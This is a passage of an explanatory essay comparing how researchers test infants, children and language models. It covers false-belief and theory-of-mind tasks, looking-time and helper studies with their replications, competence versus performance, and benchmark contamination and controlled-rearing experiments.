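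If toddlers' looks don't reliably separate knowledge from ignorance, Senju's result with 36 infants needs to be replicated before we can rely on it much. The gaze-following experiments use a different measure, so these failures don't count directly against them. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that infants could pass some of the original tasks by tracking only whether somebody knows something, without representing what that person wrongly believes. The blindfold test is still the best design for telling behaviour reading from mind reading, but the evidence that infants pass it with false beliefs is weak.

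### Goals in moving shapes

Predicting what people do also depends on knowing what they want, and researchers can test that knowledge without hidden objects. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues created the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, six sets of short silent cartoons in which simple shapes move around a grid. The researchers collected 288 responses from 11-month-olds and compared them with those of three neural networks, which had been trained on thousands of similar videos to predict an agent's next move or the next frame. They measured an infant's surprise by looking time and a network's by how far off its prediction was.

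In one task, a shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects swap places. An observer who thinks the shape wants that object will expect it to take a new route, while one who has only learned its movements will expect it to go to the same place as before. The infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object. The networks, in contrast, made larger prediction errors when the shape followed its usual object to the new location, because they had learned where it went rather than which object it was going for.

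Infants also looked longer when a shape that had always taken a direct path made an unnecessary detour, but the networks' predictions did not reflect this expectation. These were the only two of the six tasks in which infants clearly looked longer at the outcome meant to be unexpected, though in one of the others the researchers had predicted no preference. The result about goals only just reached statistical significance. The comparison is still useful because it shows what a system that predicts behaviour well in training can miss. It provides little evidence about language models, which are trained on a great many descriptions of what people want.

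### Stories about mistaken people

Language models can take the spoken version of Maxi's test without changes. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that the November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 93% of a set of false-belief stories, about as many as nine-year-olds do. The model had been trained only on text, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged by itself as models got better at language.

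Some of the stories were about Maxi's kind of problem, and others were about misleading containers. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made small changes to these stories in 2023. When he made the bag transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, but the same version of GPT-3 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. It gave the same kind of answer when Sam couldn't read the label.

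Ullman's changes had much the same purpose as the altered alphabets in analogy problems, and they also work like a true-belief control. A learner whose rule is "the person in this kind of story is mistaken" will pass every standard false-belief story but fail when the person can see what is going on. Children who think Maxi will always get it wrong have a similar problem.

The final version of Kosinski's study, published in 2024, had much stricter controls. Each of its 40 tasks included a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a task only if it answered every question about all eight stories correctly. The November 2022 model solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. The controls probably caused most of the earlier model's drop from 93% to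 20%, though the stories also differed between versions.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared three models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and stories about misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, as when a visitor tells a friend that her curtains are horrible without knowing that she has just bought them. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information.

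The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 nearly always chose correctly. It had therefore made the inference but had not committed to it in its original answers. Llama 2 had scored higher than people on these stories, but it answered that the speaker didn't know even when the story suggested otherwise. The original scores alone would have wrongly suggested that Llama 2, rather than GPT-4, was better at inferring what the speaker knew.

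Strachan and colleagues also gave altered false-belief stories like Ullman's to another 757 people, who did poorly on half of the alterations. When a model fails an altered story, that is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks theory of mind, unless someone has checked that people pass the same story. The transparent bag story, for instance, tests whether the reader notices the word "transparent" as well as whether they understand what Sam believes.

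In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued that researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind partly because some are asking whether a model gives the answers people give, while others are asking whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. A model with a very large stock of rules about behaviour could match people's answers without matching their computation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also pointed out that many tests measure other skills along with theory of mind, which makes both passes and failures hard to interpret.

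### Playing against someone who is watching

A model reading a story only observes the characters. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the model take part in an inspection game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. An employee who shirks whenever shirking has worked before will soon face an employer who expects it. To do well, the employee has to consider what the employer expects and how the employer will react to the employee's choices.

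People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against the same computer program, which adapted to them. Some models also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows their average earnings.

| | Ordinary instructions | Predicting the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
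| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

The average for people fell between GPT-5's 26.6 and GPT-4.1's 27.8, and did not differ significantly from either. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than guessing and Gemini did worse, yet both earned much more than before. Their higher earnings therefore don't show that they had a theory of mind and only needed a reminder to use it. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so making a prediction may have helped these two models mainly by making them less predictable.

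To find out how players were deciding, Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to the players' choices. One describes a player who repeats whatever has paid off, another a player who tracks how often the employer inspects, and a third a player who also anticipates how their own choices will affect the employer. The third model fitted people's choices best. Comparing models in this way separates rich and lean explanations better than comparing earnings does. However, none of the other models described a player who had simply noticed that inspections tend to follow shirking, and that player's choices might look much like those the third model predicts.

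The researchers also used a version of rock-paper-scissors that replaced the usual names with letters, so that models wouldn't rely on patterns learned from text. The opponent reasoned at one of three depths. GPT-5 adjusted its play to each and did better than people. People had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models received a written record of those rounds, so part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from these differences.

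GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models are more capable, so these results probably understate how well models now do. The best language models answer correctly at least as often as typical adults on standard false-belief stories and at least some strategic games. Their patterns of judgments match people's less closely. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026 on 258 experiments on common sense, and measured how well each model's average answers tracked people's on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model reached 0.59 on text, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. The score covers many topics besides theory of mind, and a model could lower its score by being right where people tend to be wrong.

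### A blindfold for a language model

Testing a language model with new stories has the same weakness as testing infants with new scenes, because the rule that people act on what they last saw applies to every new story. A model doesn't even have to discover the rule, since novels rely on it and psychology textbooks state it. Telling the model that a blindfold is see-through doesn't solve the problem, because the infants in the blindfold test had to find that out for themselves, and nobody had ever described to them how a person wearing such a blindfold behaves.

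A closer equivalent would give a model some experience of its own. Suppose an AI agent can look into folders with a program that has an invented name, *dalp*. The program shows a folder's contents to a randomly chosen half of the agent's copies and shows nothing to the rest. Each copy tries *dalp* for a while, then reads a log in which a second agent sees a document in folder A and starts watching the folders through *dalp*. Someone then moves the document to folder B. The log is the same for every copy and doesn't record what *dalp* showed the second agent. Copies that found *dalp* useless should expect the second agent to look in folder A, while the others should expect it to look in B.

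Passing this test would rule out a rule that depends only on the words in the log, just as the blindfold rules out a rule about covered eyes. But it would be less impressive than an infant's success, because Meltzoff and Brooks stress that a cloth in front of an infant's own eyes looks nothing like an adult in a blindfold, so the infant has to connect two very different experiences. A language model receives both its own attempts with *dalp* and the log about the second agent as text, so it could treat both as reports about what the program does. Researchers could check this by telling some copies that another agent had made the attempts. If those copies did equally well, the model's own experience would have played no special part. The model might still have understood, since Meltzoff and Brooks think infants might also learn about a blindfold by watching whether its wearer fumbles for things.

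The objection about barriers would also be harder to answer in a model's case. Eighteen-month-olds have seen a limited number of people behind barriers, but a model's training text is full of characters who miss something and act on old information. The model could easily have learned a general rule that anyone without access to a change behaves as if it hadn't happened.

At some point, a rule for predicting behavior becomes hard to tell from understanding. Lonardo and colleagues describe a mind reader as someone who connects what they observe to what they predict by representing a state in between, such as "she can see it". Suppose there are five ways to miss an event and five things that a person who missed it might do, such as search in the wrong place, ask a needless question or be surprised later. A learner with a separate rule for each combination needs 25 rules. A learner who connects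 all five causes to the state of not knowing, and that state to all five effects, needs only 10 links. An infant has had little time to learn 25 rules, which is a reason to think it represents the state instead. This reason doesn't apply to a large language model, which has had ample opportunity to learn them.

The *dalp* test could make up for some of this, because the program is new. After the model has found that *dalp* shows nothing, the researchers could ask it about all five effects. Rules about familiar ways of missing an event would not cover *dalp*, so if all five predictions changed together, the model would probably have connected the program to something the predictions share. Its answers could not establish whether that something is a concept of knowledge or a general rule about access that produces the same predictions. To investigate that, researchers would have to examine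 the model's computation or give belief tests to copies of the model saved at different points in its training.

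## When does a test credit too much or too little?

A three-year-old who says that Maxi will look in the green cupboard may not know that people can be mistaken, or she may know it but lose track of who saw what. Psychologists distinguish competence, which means having a capacity, from performance, which means showing it under the demands of a particular task. Researchers credit a child with too little when she has the capacity but fails because of some other demand of the task. They credit her with too much when she lacks the capacity but passes in some other way, as Clever Hans did. Correcting the first error can easily lead to the second, because an easier test often leaves more ways to pass without the capacity.

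### Searching and looking

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about eight months stopped reaching for a toy as soon as he covered it with a cloth, as though it had ceased to exist. He concluded that they lacked object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

But a baby who searches for a toy under a cloth also has to plan two actions, and remember the toy while carrying out the first. In 1986 Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts removed this demand by turning out the lights. They showed five-month-olds a toy on one side, kept them from reaching for it until the room was dark, and took the toy away. The babies reached more often towards the side where they had seen it. They may only have been completing a reach they had wanted to make in the light, but even that requires some memory of where the toy was.

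In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman had already used a test that didn't require babies to reach. They showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. Then they put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone. The babies looked longer at the second, seemingly impossible event.

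To measure looking time, an observer watches the baby's face, usually on a monitor, and records when the baby looks at the display. Researchers need one rule for when a look has ended and another for when the baby has lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. For example, Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, ended a trial when the baby had looked away for two seconds in a row, or after 30 seconds. She counted a baby as habituated once its looking time over three consecutive events fell below half of the total for the first three. If a baby first looked for 12, 10 and 8 seconds, a total of 30, three later looks would have to total less than 15 seconds, as looks of 6, 5 and 3 seconds do.

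Babies who only prefer new things should have looked longer when the screen stopped at 120 degrees, because they had been watching the full swing for several minutes. But babies sometimes prefer what is familiar, especially if they have not finished taking it in. Richard Bogartz, Jeanne Shinskey and Thomas Schilling (2000) varied which movement babies saw first and how often. Babies who had seen a movement only three times were more likely to prefer it afterwards than babies who had seen it seven times. The researchers concluded that how long babies looked depended on how the test event compared with what they had already watched, not on whether the event was possible.

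This explanation does not easily account for a control in the original study. When the box stood beside the screen instead of behind it, the babies did not look longer at the full swing, though it was just as familiar. However, the groups were small, and finding a preference in one group but not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

The search and looking results may also both be right. Yuko Munakata and colleagues proposed in 1997 that a baby's memory of a hidden object grows stronger with age, and that a weak memory may be enough to affect where she looks but not to guide her reach. If so, babies don't acquire object permanence at a single age, and it is a mistake to ask which test reveals their true competence.

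### A naughty teddy

Piaget's test of number conservation checks whether children know that rearranging things doesn't change how many there are. An adult lays out two equal rows of counters, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads one row out and asks again. Children under about six tend to say that the longer row has more.

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson (1974) suspected that the adult's behaviour was misleading the children. When an adult deliberately changes something and then repeats a question, a child can reasonably think that the change matters. So in their version, a "naughty" teddy bear escaped from its box and messed up one of the rows of counters. They tested 80 children aged 4 to 6. Only a minority gave the right answer when the adult moved the counters, but a clear majority did when the teddy moved them.

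Susan Rose and Marion Blank found in the same year that children also made fewer mistakes if the adult asked only once, after moving the counters. Both results suggest that Piaget's procedure led some children to give a wrong answer about something they understood.

The teddy could also have helped children who didn't understand conservation. A child who is busy watching a naughty bear may not notice that one row has become longer, and will repeat her first answer. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye (1986) checked this by having the teddy sometimes add or remove a counter, so that "the same" was wrong. Children tended to do worse on these trials when the teddy made the change than when an adult did. McGarrigle and Donaldson had removed a misleading cue, but some of the extra right answers they recorded probably came from children who had paid less attention to the counters.

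### The helper and the hinderer

The experiments with a wooden climber on a hill were at first used to argue that babies deserve more credit. J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007) that 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the character who had pushed the climber up. To rule out the possibility that babies just liked upward movement, they replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Babies then chose equally between the two characters who pushed it.

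Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suspected that babies enjoyed the climber's bounce at the top and disliked seeing the characters collide. When they removed the bounce, 7 of 8 babies preferred a neutral character, who had passed the climber without touching it, to the helper. When they moved the bounce to different points in the scene, the babies' choices changed accordingly.

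Hamlin's reply focused on the climber's eyes. In the original show, the eyes were fixed so that the climber always looked uphill, while the pupils of Scarf's climber were loose and slid downhill, which could have hidden its goal. Hamlin made one show in which the climber looked uphill but never bounced, and another in which it bounced at the top but its eyes were loose. Babies who cared about helping should prefer the helper only in the first show, while babies who liked bouncing should prefer the helper only in the second.

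| Study | What the babies saw | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2007 | Eyes uphill, bounce at the top | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose eyes, bounce at the top | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| | Loose eyes, bounce at the bottom | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| | Loose eyes, bounce at both | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Hamlin | The original videos | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| | Scarf's videos, bounce at the top | 9 of 24 (38%) |
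| | Eyes uphill, no bounce | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| | Loose eyes, bounce at the top | 12 of 25 (48%) |

Hamlin's last two groups fit the social explanation, but the results in the table were unstable. When the show had loose eyes and a bounce at the top, 75% of babies chose the helper in Scarf's laboratory and 38% did in Hamlin's. Scarf's figure came from 12 of 16 babies. If babies chose at random, 12 or more of 16 would choose the helper about once in 26 attempts. Hamlin's laboratory also left out 30 of the 78 babies in its first experiment, for reasons such as fussing or not choosing.

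Larger samples showed no reliable preference for the helper. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* reports that 16 of 32 babies chose the helper, although Hamlin had advised on the procedure. Then 37 laboratories on five continents, with Hamlin among the researchers, tested 1,018 babies aged 5 to 10 months and analyzed data from 567. In their 2024 report, 49% of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper, and 56% of those who saw an object without a goal chose the character who pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

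Babies may therefore never have had the preference that Hamlin attributed to helping and Scarf to bouncing. Large replications of the studies on syllable patterns and infant false belief have also been discouraging. In each case, researchers designed controls for rival explanations of an effect before anyone had established how large it was.

Concluding from the hill show that babies can't judge how others behave would credit them with too little, because the task also requires them to work out a wooden shape's goal and remember which character did what. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026) measured how long infants looked instead of what they reached for. They showed 12- to 24-month-olds an aggressor, a victim and a character who either protected the victim or stood by. The infants expected protectors and victims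 to share things out equally later. They expected the aggressor to be unfair in a first experiment with 160 infants, but had no clear expectation in a second with 96. These infants were older than most of those who watched the hill show, so both sets of results could be right.

### Machines that say "impossible" too often

Researchers have adapted the looking-time method for AI systems. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, by Moore, Oakes and colleagues, describes tests for a US defence research programme that tried to build systems with the common sense of infants. The systems processed short videos of moving objects and flagged scenes as implausible, which stood in for an infant's longer look.

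In one test, an object crosses a room and sometimes vanishes for a moment on the way. It may slide or fly, pass behind screens or stay in view, and be familiar from training or new. Combining these features with whether the scene is possible gives 24 kinds of scene, so researchers can compare two kinds that differ in only one respect. If a system goes wrong only when screens hide the object, for example, its problem is probably keeping track of hidden things, not vision in general.

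All the systems called possible scenes implausible more often than they called impossible scenes plausible. A system that called 70% of scenes implausible at random would be right about 70% of the impossible ones without knowing anything about objects. Moore and colleagues therefore included scenes in which hardly anything happens, to measure how readily each system calls a scene implausible without cause. Infant researchers need a similar baseline, because a baby may look longer at one display regardless of what she expects.

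### Knowledge that questions miss

Machines can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the capacity under test. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should treat these failures as they treat children's. For instance, some image-recognition systems label a patch of coloured static as an armadillo. These systems can only give labels from a fixed list, which doesn't include "static that looks a bit like an armadillo", so the error may not mean that they see differently from us. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone had people choose between the machine's label for such images and another label, people picked the machine's about three times in four.

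Firestone recommended testing people under the machine's constraints, or machines under human ones. Human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a change of a few pixels that fools a machine may be invisible to a person. To find out whether the person's way of recognising objects is more robust, researchers would have to blur the machine's input in the same way. But if a machine still fails under the same constraints as people, the difference more likely lies in its competence.

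Researchers can compare a language model's answers with the probabilities it assigns to sentences, a comparison that is impossible with children. A model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can calculate which of two sentences it rates as more likely without asking it a question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, did this with pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also asked the models to answer 1 or 2 to show which sentence was more grammatical, and swapped the order of the sentences to cancel out any bias toward one digit.

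The models did better when the researchers only compared probabilities, and this gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A model that didn't know the grammar should have done badly by both methods, so the smaller models had picked up the distinction between "chair" and "chairs" but had trouble understanding the question or connecting a sentence to a digit. Similarly, children of six to nine months look towards objects an adult names, long before they can name anything themselves.

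Hu and Frank found the same pattern with reasoning puzzles. If a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, many people say the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. Models did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the right answer and the tempting one than when the models had to write an answer. Chance explains some of this gap, because a model guessing at random would be right half the time with two options and almost never when it can write anything.

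Hu and Frank argue that a test with fewer demands is purer rather than more lenient. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, while turning it into a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. But removing a demand can also allow a simpler explanation for success, as in their grammar test. The incorrect sentence contains "that chairs", a rare word pair, so a model that had only counted word pairs would give the correct sentence a higher probability. The probabilities that small models assign show that they have learned more about English than their answers suggest, but not whether they have learned a rule about singular and plural. To test for the rule, researchers would need to compare sentences where the ungrammatical one contains the more common word pairs.

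Researchers can also underrate machines by expecting too much of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. People did poorly on many of the altered false-belief stories and most of the CreativityBench problems, so researchers have good reason to test people rather than assume they would succeed.

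### The same mistakes or only the same score?

A child and a model can both score 60% on a test while getting different questions right. In LEVANTE-bench, Tan and colleagues therefore compared which tasks were hard for children and for models, which questions were hard within each task, and which wrong answers each group chose. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind, completing visual patterns and recognising rotated shapes.

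Software had chosen the questions to suit each child, so a nine-year-old might have faced harder ones than a six-year-old with the same score. The researchers allowed for this by estimating each child's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The researchers could then estimate how children would have done on questions they had never seen. (The full version also allowed for guessing.)

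The tasks that were hard for more accurate models tended to be the ones that were hard for people, although the match was still weaker than between two halves of the human sample. Within a task, the correlations between model and human results were mostly positive but small. For example, the children's scores differed between questions about the facts of a story, emotions and false beliefs, while the models did about equally well on all three.

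To compare wrong answers, Tan and colleagues put each question to each model at least ten times and measured how far its spread of answers was from the children's:

divergence = sum over the options of (children's share × log(children's share ÷ model's share))

Suppose 60% of children choose the right answer, 30% choose one tempting wrong answer and 5% choose each of the other two. A model with the same shares has a divergence of 0. A model that is also right 60% of the time but spreads its mistakes evenly has a divergence of about 0.15, using natural logarithms. The two models are equally accurate, but only the first chooses the tempting answer as often as the children do.

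On mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models came closest to children of lower ability, who were often younger, and larger models came closer to children of higher ability. But the divergence measure depends heavily on accuracy, so this pattern may not mean that models develop as children do. If a model never chooses an option that 5% of children choose, that option alone adds more than 1.2 to the divergence, because the researchers replaced a share of zero with a share of one in a trillion. A large model that always answers correctly will therefore be closest to the children who make the fewest mistakes, whatever those mistakes are. Comparing only the wrong answers would better test whether models and children make similar mistakes.

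For vocabulary and visual patterns, the match depended more on the particular model than on the children's ability. So small models do not generally behave like small children, even by this measure.

In LEVANTE-bench, the researchers also caught a test that gave models too much credit. In preliminary tests on rotated shapes, where guessing gives 50%, three models designed for spatial reasoning each scored exactly 59.0%, which is what a model would get by always favouring the same position on the list of answers. Once the researchers shuffled the options, no model they tried scored reliably above chance, however the question was asked.

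### Making a comparison fair

The wording of instructions can affect scores more than the differences researchers hope to measure. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a small version of Qwen 3.5 scored 29.6% on the mathematics questions with the basic wording and 57.0% when asked to reason step by step. The same request lowered small models' scores on vocabulary. Telling the model that it was an expert raised the visual pattern score of one version of InternVL by 12.7 percentage points and lowered that of a smaller version by 20.3.

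Identical wording is therefore not necessarily fair, just as it was not fair to ask children the same question twice. But researchers favour the models if they pick the best of many wordings for each model and give children only one. Tan and colleagues chose a single short instruction that worked comparatively well even for the models it suited least. Before the test begins, researchers could also let people and models practise on separate questions until both clearly understand the task.

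People and models should also receive the same information in a form they can use, unlike in ConceptARC, where people saw colours and models were given digits. If a model can't make out the pictures in a test, its score is weak evidence of how well it reasons. A simple check is to ask both people and models to describe the test material before they draw any conclusions from it.

No single measure would have been enough in any of these disputes. Researchers can use looking times with babies who can't yet search, but familiarity might explain the results. Reaching in the dark is harder to explain by familiarity, but the babies may only be finishing an action they had already started. A result that appears with both methods is more convincing than a stronger result with one. The same is true of results that appear in both a model's probabilities and its written answers. *On Evaluating Cognitive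 Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* also recommends repeating each question to check whether the model is consistent, a step that studies of AI systems often leave out.

Researchers should also say beforehand what result would count against the view they favour. Hamlin, for example, designed two shows for which the social and the bouncing explanations predicted opposite results. Spelke had asked something similar of sceptics in 1998. Replying to Marshall Haith, who thought infant researchers were too fond of rich interpretations, she argued that no hypothesis should be "considered guilty until proven innocent", and that anyone who explains infants' behaviour by simple sensory processes must provide evidence for those processes too.

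A prediction of this kind is useful only if the study is large enough to show when it is wrong. Suppose 60% of babies really prefer the helper. With 24 babies, a researcher would have only about a 10% chance of getting a statistically significant result, so not getting one would hardly count against the preference. With 300 babies the chance would be over 90%, so a nonsignificant result would be a good reason to abandon the prediction.

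## What changes when the subject is a trained model?

Frank proposed testing language models with the methods of developmental psychology in addition to the usual computational methods. But psychologists designed the developmental methods for subjects who can't read. A baby watching the hill show knows nothing about it, while a language model may have read the original study, the replies to it and several textbook summaries. Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warns in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* that human psychology tests "rely on many assumptions that may not hold for large language models".

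Psychologists can also assume that nobody has systematically corrected a child's wrong answers to similar questions, and that a trivial change of wording won't change the child's answer much. Neither assumption is safe with a model. But researchers can choose everything a model reads, keep copies of it from every stage of its training, and alter its internal workings, none of which they can do with a child.

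### Has the model met the test before?

Contamination is the presence of a test, or close variants of it, in a model's training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found that they could recall items from well-known questionnaires, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *GenPT* (2026) reports strong evidence that image-processing models had been trained on the pictures from classic personality tests.

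Newly written questions can still follow a plot the model already knows. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) describes a program that generates stories about who saw what. Some followed the plot of the Sally-Anne test, a famous version of Maxi's story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered all of these correctly but did much worse on random stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same program, so people could follow them. The researchers searched for five-word sequences from their stories in C4, a large collection of web pages often used in training, and found none, so the models had probably never seen these sentences even though they knew the plot.

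Invented terms have the same weakness, because a model can still recognise the puzzle under new names. Kosoy and colleagues renamed the blickets after LaMDA cited blicket papers, and they also changed Sally and Anne to Rose and Eliza. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on three versions of the Sally-Anne story, but notes that the test's fame might explain them because all three have the same structure.

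Changing a story's structure, as Ullman did when he made the popcorn bag transparent, is a better check because it changes the right answer. But once someone publishes the altered stories, they can enter the next model's training data, and people may find them hard too.

Searching the training data would be more direct, but most companies keep theirs private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, so researchers can search it. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 3 (2025) for "semantic duplicates", items that teach the solution to a test question in different words. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists, and a language model judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. The researchers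 found duplicates of every problem in one programming test and of 76% of the problems in another. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

These duplicates can also raise scores on questions that have no duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and then tested it on both halves.

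| Extra training | MuSR questions with duplicates in training | Other MuSR questions | A different test, with detective stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Rewritten versions | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |

The model improved by about 20 points on questions it had not seen in any form. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because what the model learned worked across one test but not on related tests. The evidence that it didn't help on related tests is weak. Guessing gives about 24% on the detective stories, and a test that a model can barely do may not show an improvement. Gains on a programming test did extend to a related one. The researchers estimate that each duplicated question naturally has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples.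 Even at that rate, scores on the other MuSR questions ended up 10 to 11 points higher than without duplicates.

If a search of the training text finds no duplicates, that is only weak evidence that there are none. Spiesberger and colleagues had the resources to search only 1% of the text from the first stage of training, and their judge missed almost a third of one type of duplicate.

A high score doesn't prove contamination either. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on six entire tests averaged 53% on them, while a model with a similar amount of clean training averaged 42%. A third model, with far more clean training, averaged 61%.

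### Corrected answers and changeable answers

After learning to predict text, most models go through feedback training, where they learn to give answers that people rate highly. Kosoy and colleagues suspected that this could remove the wrong answers that reveal a missing ability without teaching the model that ability. LaMDA had not had this training, so its mistakes were easier to interpret.

Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, recommends comparing models from before and after feedback training. If only the later model passes a test, feedback may have taught it the answers or just how to respond to questions. Comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers, as Hu and Frank did, can help tell these apart because the earlier model doesn't have to follow instructions. But companies often release only the later version.

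Lin also describes a study in which typing errors in survey questions changed models' answers, although people would usually ignore such errors. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) used the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Some models said that diverting it was acceptable but then did not do it. A person can also think an act acceptable and be unwilling to do it, so these answers need not be inconsistent. But most models also answered differently when an aircraft replaced the trolley, which should have made no difference.

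Researchers can vary the wording, shuffle the options and repeat each question. Kosoy and colleagues ran every task ten times. But ten runs of one model show only how much that model's answers vary, so they can't stand in for ten children. Lin cites a project that repeated 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. In six of them, the model gave almost the same answer every time, so more runs would add little. Researchers have to train several models separately to get something closer to a group of children.

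### Choosing what a model reads

In controlled rearing, researchers remove chosen evidence from a model's training text, then test what the model has learned without it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days". These phrases are odd because "a" usually goes with a singular noun, and "a five days" is wrong. They are also rare. A search of a 100-million-word collection, roughly as much language as a person might meet while growing up, found 2,448 of them, in about 0.02% of the sentences.

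Misra and Mahowald removed all 2,448, repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same, and trained small models from scratch. They then compared each correct phrase with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". The model had to give the correct phrase the highest score:

score = log(probability of the phrase in context ÷ probability from word frequencies alone) ÷ length of the phrase

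Dividing by the second probability stops a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common.

Models trained on the full text got 70% of the items right, and those that had never seen such a phrase got 47%. A model that scored the five versions at random would put the correct phrase first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% because they treat the four comparisons as separate coin tosses, but all four involve the same correct phrase. Both scores are well above either figure. Simple models that tracked only sequences of two or four words got none of the items right.

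The search could have missed some examples, so the researchers tested how much a few would matter by replacing 300 of the phrases with a scrambled form. The models' results hardly changed. In another version, they changed all the phrases to the order "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored 37% on that order and 43% on the correct order, which they had not seen.

So something in the rest of English must favour the correct order. Misra and Mahowald looked for it by also removing phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Models trained without them gave the missing phrase clearly lower scores. Removing a much larger random set of sentences lowered the scores less.

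Copying cannot explain the 47%, because there was almost certainly too little to copy. The models extended a pattern from related phrases, much as a child might form "wugs" by analogy with "bugs". Researchers who test a child with an invented word cannot be this sure of what the child has heard. But the experiment tested only which word orders the models accepted, not whether they could interpret the phrases.

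In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) applied the method to a roughly 40-year-old debate about children. Young children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby" but later stop, although adults rarely correct their grammar systematically. They may stop because they keep hearing "made the baby laugh" where "laughed the baby" would have fitted, or because they treat every ordinary use of "laugh" as evidence against the odd one. Researchers struggle to separate these explanations in people, because "made the baby laugh" is itself an ordinary use of "laugh" and nobody has a full record of what a child has heard.

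Wang and colleagues trained models on transcripts of conversations between children and adults. For each of six verbs, they removed either sentences like "made the baby laugh" or the same number of other sentences with that verb. If sentences like "made the baby laugh" teach a model to avoid "laughed the baby", models trained without them should give "laughed the baby" a higher probability than models trained without the other sentences. They gave it a lower one. Models may learn from "made the baby laugh" that "laugh" works like "boil", since people say both "made the water boil" and "boiled the water". The predicted effect appeared only when the researchers removed such sentences for all the verbs together, and it was weak.

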